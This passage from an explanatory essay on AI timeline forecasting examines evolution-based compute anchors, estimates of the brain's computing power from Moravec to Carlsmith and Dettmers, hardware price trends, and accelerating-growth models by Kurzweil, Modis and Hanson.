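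Erdil then reduces this number for four reasons. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three orders of magnitude. Real physical systems use much more than the minimum energy (four or five orders), most of the energy that reaches the Earth plays no part in evolution (two or three), and the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 (two). Together, these corrections remove ten to thirteen orders of magnitude and leave 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil uses 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

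Erdil presents this as a safe upper limit, not his best guess. He argues that for a physical process nobody understands very well, a loose limit is much easier to justify than a tight one. Shulman and Bostrom's totals for the two most detailed models of a neuron, 4×10⁴⁷ FLOP and above, are hundreds to millions of times higher than his limit. If he is roughly right, those totals measure the computation needed to simulate the chemistry and electricity of neurons, not computation that animals performed. Similarly, calculating the path of every molecule in a falling stone would take an immense amount of arithmetic, even though the stone falls without any arithmetic being done.

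Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the limit by replacing the physical minimum with human efficiency. People presumably get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average, since most sunlight only warms rock and water or reflects back into space. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the Earth's energy by the energy a person uses per FLOP. This gives an upper limit of about 2×10⁴⁰ FLOP when counting the whole body's energy use, and 6×10⁴⁰ when counting only the brain's. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10⁴¹.

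The first of these results does not follow from the method they describe. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 joules a second. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. The Earth receives 4×10³³ joules of sunlight in a billion years, enough at that rate for 4×10⁴⁶ FLOP, about two million times more than they report. The brain-only figure has a similar gap, and their written report explains neither. Counting only the energy that plants and algae capture, roughly a thousandth of the sunlight, would still give about 4×10⁴³ FLOP.

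So the estimate of 2×10⁴⁰ gives little independent support to Cotra's figure, even though the two seem to agree. The method also depends on how much computation a brain performs, for which Ahuja and Schmidt cite estimates from 10¹² to 7×10²¹ FLOP/s. They call the conversion from energy to FLOP "weird" and warn that it might be fundamentally flawed.

Energy limits also don't show how much computation it would take to simulate an environment. Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself did. A computer might therefore need more energy to repeat evolution than evolution used.

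### Neural activity and the work of selection

The molecular estimate may be impractical, but the argument behind it is harder to dismiss. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* compares evolution with learning. When a child learns, the brain's own activity changes the brain, so it makes sense to count that activity. Evolution changes DNA instead, and an animal's thoughts affect the next generation only by helping or hindering survival and reproduction. The same is true of its heartbeat, its digestion and the weather. The essay concludes that neural activity has no "privileged position" in evolution.

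Nematodes supply all of the computation in Cotra's estimate, but their lineage split from ours as long ago as that of octopuses, so no useful mutation in a nematode since then has passed into the human line. The amount of neural computation also doesn't measure how much selection took place. If worms lived twice as long and had the same number of offspring, each generation would perform twice the neural computation, but selection would have no more offspring to act on.

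Ahuja and Schmidt also question whether neural activity measures progress toward intelligence. They cite an estimate that training the language model GPT-4 took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, which Cotra's ancestral population performs in about two seconds. By that measure, training GPT-4 should have made about as much progress as two seconds of worm evolution.

Counting neurons makes more sense as an estimate of the computation needed to test candidates as extensively as nature did. An engineer who wanted to repeat evolution would have to run the candidates' brains to see how they behave, including those in branches that lead nowhere, since nobody knows in advance which branch will succeed. The total doesn't measure how much design work the tests accomplished. To measure that, Shulman and Bostrom point to other methods, such as counting generations and population sizes, calculating mathematical limits on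 the speed of selection, and using genomes to measure how fast species have changed. Lin suggests considering the number of possible brain designs and how long different search methods would take to go through them. None of these methods has yet produced a competing estimate in FLOP.

### Upper bound or best guess

10⁴¹ FLOP is a strict upper bound on the computation AI requires only if rerunning evolution with that much computation would reliably produce human-level intelligence. The figure does not meet this condition, because it leaves out the environment and the bodies and assumes that Earth was not unusually lucky. Sempere finds the basic idea persuasive but thinks the missing environment weakens the estimate as an argument. He recommends that most people change their forecasts by only 0.1 to 10 percent, depending on how much they relied on the estimate.

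A total in FLOP also doesn't account for the limit on how fast a simulation can run. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer must simulate a thousandth of a second, about the length of a nerve impulse, in a trillionth of a second. Present processors take a few hundred trillionths of a second per step. Buying more processors would not solve this, because the generations have to be simulated in order. Engineers would need to shorten the animals' lives or skip most of the generations, and would then no longer be repeating what evolution did.

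In Cotra's model, 10⁴¹ is the median requirement only if human methods of designing and training AI are about as efficient as natural selection, an assumption that few people hold. Cotra considers this one possibility among several and gives it modest weight. She also assigns some probability to all of her biological comparisons being too low, so she does not treat evolution's total as an upper limit.

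The estimate is still a rough ceiling for people who expect engineers to save at least as much computation on the search as they would use for an environment and repeated attempts. That expectation is reasonable because natural selection is so wasteful, but it is a judgment about engineering and can't be derived from counts of worms or insects.

Karnofsky defends this looser use in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by brute trial and error. But he argues that if computation on the scale of all animal brains in history becomes affordable by 2100, as Cotra projects, a shortage of computing power will probably no longer be the main obstacle by then, and researchers will have had decades to work on the others. An error of one order of magnitude hardly weakens this argument, though an error of six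 would, because it could delay the date by decades.

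## Estimating the brain's computing power and when hardware would match it

An estimate of a single brain's computing power concerns only how fast a finished mind has to run, so it doesn't need to account for simpler animals such as worms, their environment, or the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky. Moravec made several such estimates from the 1970s onwards and combined them with the falling price of computers to forecast when machines would match the brain. Enough time has passed to compare his forecasts with actual hardware.

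### From the retina to the brain

Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job computers could already do, and he chose the retina. As Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes it, the human retina is less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, with about 100 million neurons. A million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, and each fibre signals edges or motion in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a comparable video image, so a computer doing the retina's job must perform

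100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

Engineers then measured computer speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and in that unit the retina comes to 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling by volume gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This estimate allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He assumed that an efficient program could do the work of a group of about a thousand neurons without copying them. His method therefore largely avoids the objection that neurons are more complicated than switches. Whatever happens inside the retina's neurons contributes to the edges and movements it detects, so the comparison already accounts for it, unless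 the retina also does something that nobody has noticed.

The step from the retina to the whole brain is much less secure. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange between Moravec and his readers, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, highly optimized and repetitive, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg also preferred to scale up by the number of neurons, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too low. But scaling by neurons would lower the figure. By Sandberg's count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gives 10¹² to 10¹³ instructions per second.

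Moravec defended scaling by volume on the grounds that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one, and should get as much computation as it can from a given volume of tissue. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computation per unit volume than ordinary brain tissue. It has to be thin and transparent, which may have led evolution to pack more computation into it, or may have prevented an even better design.

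Moravec also checked his figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a computer with about 3 million MIPS. This is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The match is hardly a test of the figure, because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov applied. If Deep Blue had won with a thousandth of the brain's estimated power, a thousandth would have seemed just as plausible.

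### From an estimate to a date

The time until hardware is fast enough equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec estimated that personal computers in 1999 were about a million times too slow to do the work of a human brain, a gap of 20 doublings. The computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Twenty doublings would take 20 years at the fastest of these rates and 40 at the slowest. Moravec expected the gap to close in two or three decades.

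If computing power doubles every one to two years, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the predicted date by only three to seven years. An error in the doubling time can shift it more. Closing a millionfold gap takes 20 years longer if each doubling takes two years instead of one. These forecasts therefore depend more on the economics of making chips than on neuroscience, unless the estimate for the brain is wrong by many orders of magnitude.

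### Moravec's dates and the machines that were built

Moravec's first detailed forecast failed because of the hardware trend. In the 1976 essay, he calculated that the brain was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected cheap microprocessors to speed this up, with a hundredfold fall in the next five years and a tenfold fall in the five after that. The parts for a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 already cost about $1,000. He therefore reasoned that by 1986 a million dollars would buy the computing power of a million such machines, which would put human equivalence within reach.

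In the mid-1980s, the Sun-3, a typical research workstation, cost about $10,000 and ran at about 1 MIPS, roughly the speed of a PDP-10. The Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time, had only the computing power of one retina, and Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot* estimated that matching the whole brain would take ten thousand Crays. AI was correspondingly weak, and Moravec recalled that mobile robots of the 1980s could not reliably cross a room.

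Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) raised the estimate for the brain to 10¹³ operations per second. It forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. The supercomputer came early: *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, at a cost of about $6 million, and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. This did not bring human-level AI. The robot company Seegrid was then building vehicles that steered by sight using about 10⁹ operations per second, which by Moravec's figures is the brainpower of a guppy.

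In 1998, Moravec used volume instead of neuron counts to estimate the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ operations per second. He forecast that cheap machines would match this in the 2020s, and home computers before 2030. Recent prices broadly support his forecast. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4×10¹² bit-operations per second. This measure multiplies a chip's operations by the number of binary digits in each. For 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, it equals about 9×10¹⁰ operations per second, so $1,000 buys roughly 10¹⁴.

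The match is looser than it looks because Epoch AI uses manufacturers' specified peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, and counts the price of the chip without the rest of the computer. Many of these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so $1,000 buys a fraction of one, not a home computer. The chips are also specialized for neural-network arithmetic, whereas Moravec based his MIPS figures on ordinary benchmark programs. He doubted that specialized hardware would keep its advantage for long, because general-purpose computers had usually caught up by the time programmers had learned to use the specialized hardware.

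The yearly doubling of the late 1990s did not last either. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec mentions a new $1,600 Apple laptop that ran at over 500 MIPS. Getting from there to 100 million MIPS took about 18 doublings between 1999 and 2025, or one every year and a half. Extending the yearly rate would have given a date around 2017, so his less precise "2020s" was the better forecast.

None of these dates was quite a prediction of when human-level AI would arrive. *Rise of the Robots* predicts that robots with computers this powerful will start to rival human intelligence by 2050, two decades or more after the hardware becomes cheap. Moravec expected the software to develop gradually as commercial robots improved, with robots reaching a lizard's perceptual and motor skill by about 2010.

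### Carlsmith's four methods

Moravec's retina calculation is an example of what Carlsmith calls the functional method, which takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do and scales up the computation they need to the whole brain. Carlsmith's 2020 report compares this method with three others, drawing on conversations with more than thirty experts. The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle to calculate the most computation the brain could do. The communication method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, starts from how much information the brain can move.

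Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which gives a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A basic version multiplies the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often signals arrive at them and by the operations needed for each signal. Carlsmith gives less weight to functional estimates, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody is sure how much computation it would take to fully reproduce what the retina does. Some recent neural network models of retinal neurons imply higher estimates than Moravec's, but Carlsmith treats them as very weak evidence.

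The limit method gives a rough ceiling on the brain's computing power. A brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP requires erasing at least one bit, the brain can do at most about 7×10²¹ FLOP/s, and it probably does far less because cells are not perfectly efficient. Carlsmith estimates a less than 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain.

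Carlsmith's central judgment is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure, is more likely than not to be enough. He calls the calculations back-of-the-envelope and notes that experts willing to discuss the subject may lean towards low numbers. The estimates are also based on the assumption that there is enough memory, which can be wrong. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connection strengths in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

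### Higher estimates

Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, reached a figure a million times higher than Carlsmith's and called it a lower bound. Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, argued that older estimates treat dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, as passive cables. Experiments had shown that dendrites produce electrical spikes of their own, which makes a single neuron resemble a small neural network. Dettmers's calculation multiplies 86 billion neurons by 200 time steps a second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and 250 dendritic branches per neuron. It also includes a factor of five for the recent history of the synapses and another five for that of the branches:

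8.6×10¹⁰ × 200 × 10,000 × 5 × 250 × 5 ≈ 10²¹ FLOP/s

Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, objects to multiplying synapses by branches, because this counts a separate calculation for every pair even though most synapses are not on the branch they are paired with. A program could process the synapses first and then combine their effects branch by branch, which takes about 10,250 operations instead of 2.5 million. It could also keep a running record of each neuron's state, which makes the two factors of five unnecessary. Most synapses are inactive at any given moment, which saves roughly another factor of ten. Together these changes make the total about 50,000 times smaller.

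Byrnes warns against taking the reduced figure as an estimate, since it shows only that 10²¹ is badly supported. He added in December 2025 that this part of the criticism had become more convincing. It is persuasive because Byrnes accepts Dettmers's biology and changes only the arithmetic.

The mechanisms that Dettmers left out, such as changes in gene activity and the work of non-neuronal cells, are harder to assess. Byrnes replies that biological complexity need not mean much computation. For example, neurons form complicated circuits to produce a regular rhythm, which a programmer can produce with one line of code. Byrnes also argues that because people can learn rocket engineering, which our ancestors never practised, the brain's way of learning is probably general and may be fairly simple. Byrnes describes these points as intuitions, and evidence that a particular molecular process is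 essential to thought would easily outweigh them.

Research published in 2025 and 2026 has not settled which details matter. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call this a central unresolved question in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, but the measurements they collect narrow the simplest mechanistic estimate. The neocortex has about 164 trillion synapses. Neurons recorded in the human cortex and hippocampus typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest, and some cortical neurons average 10 to 20 or more during tasks. If each signal arriving at a synapse counts as one operation, the neocortex would need between 8×10¹³ and 7×10¹⁴ FLOP/s at rest, and about 2×10¹⁵ to 3×10¹⁵ FLOP/s if every neuron fired 10 to 20 times a second.

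These low firing rates reduce some older estimates. Sandberg reached 10¹⁶ in 1998 by assuming 10¹⁴ connections between groups of cortical neurons and 100 spikes a second. With one spike a second, the same calculation gives Moravec's 10¹⁴. However, the recordings come mostly from patients and cover few neurons, and the calculation assumes one operation per signal. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as its unit and gives a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, noting that the question has no canonical answer.

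Simulations that copy neurons in detail need much more computing power. *CerebroSim* (2026) reports a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons, that ran on the supercomputer Fugaku at 7.3×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would require about 7×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and more if the mouse simulation ran slower than real time. If thought depends on that much detail, Carlsmith's range is too low by a factor of at least several hundred.

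The table shows how much the disagreement matters. It uses Epoch AI's average price for 16-bit operations at the end of 2025 and assumes that performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years.

| FLOP/s for one brain | Source | Price of the chips, end of 2025 | When $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | $110 | Already |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, 1998 | $1,100 | About 2026 |
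| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central figure | $11,000 | About 2032 |
| 10¹⁶ | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | $110,000 | About 2037 |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's range | $1.1 million | About 2043 |
| 10²¹ | Dettmers | $11 billion | About 2066 |

The later dates depend heavily on the assumed trend. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which supports a doubling time of about 1.7 years over a longer period. But an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found a doubling time of 2.46 years, which would delay the last date in the table to the 2080s.

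Dettmers expects the trend to stop well before then. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he argues that the difficulty of moving data between memory and processors limits further progress, while the engineer Dan Fu replies that developers still waste much of the performance of existing chips. Zanichelli and colleagues also find that memory and the connections between chips, not arithmetic, limit simulations of mammal brains. A brain-sized machine may therefore cost more than a price per FLOP/s suggests.

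### Whether hardware is enough

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's former adviser, doubted from the start that computing power was the main obstacle. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought the computers of 1976 might be enough if people programmed them well. Moravec recalled McCarthy's joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

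McCarthy used Moravec's own figures to test whether researchers lacked only computing speed. By those figures, a PDP-10 would take about 160,000 seconds, or nearly two days, to process one picture as fully as the human visual system does, and a newer model would take about nine hours. If researchers had known how to do this and lacked only speed, they could have slowly processed a single picture as a demonstration. They had not done so, which suggested to McCarthy that they did not know what to program.

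This objection is strong against the claim that 1976 methods were adequate but weaker against Moravec's more practical argument. Moravec wanted more power partly so that researchers could compare rival methods by experiment, and a researcher who waits two days for each result can try very few ideas in a career. McCarthy partly agreed, writing that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

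Moravec (1998) also makes a historical argument in *Power and Presence*. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because spending per researcher fell as computing got cheaper. Moravec explains that AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, but shrinking budgets and a growing number of researchers left them with $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. When the power available to each program began to double every year after 1990, machines started to read text, recognize speech and drive across the country.

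Hanson asked whose hardware sets the pace of AI progress. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the best computer available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that the best machines had also failed to improve, and his evidence mostly concerned ordinary ones. Hanson added that the successes Moravec cited came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the limit there. Those researchers worked on problems they thought were limited by knowledge, where faster machines might not help.

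Moravec replied that AI laboratories could not afford supercomputers, and that the exotic machines they did get were hard to use. He had tried his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop computer ran at 20. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, but called it "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances at the time.

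Moravec also sketched a model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20, when those computers become fast enough. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have fast enough hardware by year 14, but Moravec thought they could not do enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model lacked its most important part, a formula for how successful trials depend on both machines and people. Without one, Moravec could not say how much more hardware would speed up progress.

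Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, mentioned Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which had promised huge numbers of logical inferences per second and produced little. Duch argued that both speed and the right structure were necessary. Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence with a brain a thousand times smaller. This is a good argument that size is necessary, but not that it is sufficient, since elephants have larger brains than people.

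### What large neural networks have settled

The success of large neural networks supports Moravec on the point where he and McCarthy differed most in practice. Even Dettmers, who rejects forecasts like Moravec's, writes that sound ideas from the 1990s were unworkable until researchers ran them on graphics chips, and that progress was then rapid. Moravec also foresaw that programs would learn most of their content from examples as computers grew more powerful, because no programmer could set so many parameters by hand.

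Learning from examples also partly answers Hanson's question about knowledge. Carlsmith observes that training turns computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to make. Once a great deal of human knowledge existed as digital text, machines could acquire it largely by processing that text, so faster hardware helped with problems that researchers had thought were limited by knowledge.

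But hardware did not do this alone. Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, above the top of Carlsmith's range, but it was not a mind. Researchers have since simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics chips without producing human intelligence, because nobody has the data to connect and adjust those neurons as a real brain does. McCarthy was right that computing power does not guarantee intelligence without suitable ideas. He also suggested that the machines of 1976 could have been enough, which remains an open question because the success of large networks does not rule out smaller ones.

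The success of neural networks also does not confirm 10¹⁴ or any other estimate of the brain's computing power, since a network may do a task differently from the brain. Moravec also wrongly expected robots to acquire animal-like perception and movement first, as a foundation for reasoning. Language models learned to converse and write programs from text without controlling a body.

His largest misjudgment was economic. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial person when millions of real people were available, so AI would have to wait for $1,000 machines. Yet he explained in the same paper that a factory could train a program once, on a computer a thousand times more powerful than a robot's, and then copy the result into any number of robots. A trained program that can be copied is worth far more than one worker's wages, so developers have spent hundreds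 of millions of dollars on single training runs. Hanson asked whose hardware sets the pace. Recently it has mostly been that of the few organizations with the largest computers, and the price of a home computer is a poor guide to when they can build something.

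## Treating evolution and technology as one accelerating process

Moravec's forecasts extended a trend in the price of computers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed more broadly that computers are the latest stage of a process that has been speeding up since life began. If life, culture and machines all lie on one accelerating curve, then the next stage is superhuman intelligence, and a forecaster can read its date off the curve.

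### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) attributes the acceleration to feedback, with each stage of evolution producing better methods that speed up the next. DNA made it possible to record successful designs, the body plans of the Cambrian period made it quicker to evolve organs such as the brain, and computers now help engineers design faster computers. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and this further feedback makes the growth rate itself increase.

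The evidence is a chronology. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, while major changes in the Cambrian took tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* developed in hundreds of thousands of years, and the first technologies, such as fire and the wheel, in tens of thousands. By the year 1000, a major change took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) graphs a similar list of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, plotting how long ago each happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

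Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He seems to have applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade, since a smoothly rising rate gives about 15,000 years. A much larger problem is that a year of progress is hard to define.

His dates for hardware are more definite. He estimated the brain's computing power at 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023 and the power of ten billion brains around 2049. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his best-known forecasts, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls the second event the Singularity.

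Moravec also found that the capacity of computers had grown about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, reports that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years after the Cambrian explosion. If computing power per dollar doubles every one to two years, it grows 17 to 34 million times faster, which roughly agrees with Moravec's figure. However, this ratio compares brain size with computing power per dollar, and neither measures intelligence.

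### Three kinds of growth

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it applies when a quantity's growth rate goes to infinity, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. Kurzweil's Singularity does not meet this definition, because he states in his essay that growth rates will remain finite, though extraordinarily large.

Growth curves differ in how the speed of growth depends on the size already reached. In exponential growth, a quantity X grows in proportion to itself, so dX/dt = rX. Its doubling time never changes, and X is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the speed rises faster than X does. The simplest case is

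dX/dt = kX², which gives X = 1/(k(T − t))

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and X becomes infinite at the date T. An S-shaped curve, also called a logistic curve, has a ceiling M:

dX/dt = rX(1 − X/M), which gives X = M/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date when X reaches half the ceiling. While X is much smaller than M, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and grow by about 1 percent in the first year.

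| Years | S-curve with a ceiling of 20 | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.60 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.29 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.48 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 500 | 17.7 | 148 | Infinite since year 100 |

After ten years, a measurement error of 1 percent would be enough to hide whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve. The physicist Theodore Modis calculates in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) that an exponential exceeds the matching S-curve by 15 percent only when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. Until then, noisy data may fit both curves equally well, so they can't show whether the ceiling is ten times the present level or a million times.

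Hyperbolic curves have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to human population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about eight billion. Hanson found that the best hyperbolic fit to world economic output reaches infinity in 2004. Both series accelerated for a long time and then stopped accelerating.

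*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes testing for runaway growth by measuring p, which is how strongly a quantity's speed of growth responds to its size. If p is 1, growth is exponential, and if p stays above 1, the quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. Because limits on memory, power or data transfer could later reduce a p that is above 1 today, the test also checks whether such limits are holding growth back.

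Kurzweil's model of computing lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. He assumes that knowledge of how to build computers grows in proportion to the computing power in use. If spending on computers were constant, this would give exponential growth. Kurzweil adds spending that grows exponentially, which makes the exponent itself grow exponentially. (The last formula in his derivation is a slip, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the curve he fits to twentieth-century machines has the right form.)

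Kurzweil's law differs from an ordinary Moore's law because its growth rate rises over time, but that rise has not continued. His fitted curve implies that computing power per dollar should have been doubling every eleven months by 2023, whereas Epoch AI recently estimated a doubling time of 1.7 years. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's own data put computing power per $1,000 in 2023 two orders of magnitude below his forecast.

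### Choosing the milestones

The straight line in Kurzweil's graph is less impressive than it looks. With roughly this slope, the gap between each milestone and the next is a fixed fraction of the time from the earlier one to the present. If the fraction is one half, a milestone 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on, with infinitely many before the date of the graph. People who remember recent events in more detail than old ones will produce this pattern in any century, and history will always seem to converge on their own lifetime.

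Modis's criticism is awkward for Kurzweil because Kurzweil relied on his data. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) explains that Kurzweil's 2005 book presents 28 milestones that Modis had compiled from thirteen sources. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) recalls a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook because she thought it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either, and wrote that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern.

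He still thinks the pattern is mostly real. He argues that people are unlikely to forget the few most important events, and that his results depend mainly on milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent for many to have been forgotten. These arguments address the worry that past events have been forgotten better than the worry that recent ones are overrated.

His method has problems of its own. Modis collected 128 milestones, including 25 that ChatGPT suggested and he edited, and grouped them into 14 clusters. He found the clusters with a histogram whose time intervals get wider further back, which partly builds in the growing gaps between them. He then assumes that all the clusters are equally important and defines the complexity each one adds as

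added complexity = importance / time until the next milestone

The resulting curve therefore plots only the inverse of the gaps and doesn't measure complexity independently. Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to it and concludes that complexity is at its peak and about to decline. He dates the AI milestone to 2023 and expects the next around 2050, followed by others at ever longer intervals. Kurzweil drew the opposite conclusion from largely the same history.

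Modis tried to compare the two forecasts with events. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he points out that an exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he sees none. His own S-curve predicted a milestone around 2033, possibly involving AI, and he later counted it as having arrived ten years early. But a supporter of the exponential trend could count the smartphone as the 2008 milestone and the network design behind modern language models as the 2018 one. Neither forecast can clearly be shown wrong without a rule for what counts as a milestone.

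Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve and eventually reaches a limit, but says that a new one then takes over. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology to continue the growth of computing, after electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. He doesn't expect the ultimate limits of matter and energy to become an issue for a couple of centuries. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves usually forms part of a larger one, which also levels off.

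Neither pattern is a law of nature. Four successful changes of technology are modest evidence that a fifth will arrive in time. Modis, for his part, has predicted limits too early. He wrote that the Internet boom was over for the time being and that it was reasonable to expect a decade of slow growth, but the number of users kept rising quickly.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson uses estimates of world economic output over two million years instead of choosing milestones. He describes growth as a sequence of exponential modes rather than a single accelerating curve. Growth within each mode is steady until a faster way of growing becomes possible and takes over the economy. He suggests that a new mode might require a minimum size of economy or level of technology, which would explain why it didn't start earlier.

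His preferred model has three economic modes, and he adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier one.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble one of these three. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each speed-up factor gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the speed-up will happen, he assumes that the industrial mode will last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode did. Using hunting gives 1996 and using farming gives 1976, but no such speed-up occurred in either year. Using brain growth gives 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

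The precision of the doubling time is misleading because the estimate comes from only three ratios, one of which compares brain size with economic output. Hanson's alternative model, which adds four exponentials, fits history almost as well but gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. The alternative did better when he tested both models on data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold.

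Growth since then has also been slower than the preferred model implies. The model places the midpoint of the transition from farming to industry in 2020, when its formula implies world growth of about 5.5 percent a year, but actual growth has been little more than half that. An abstract of another version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) cautiously concludes that history "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

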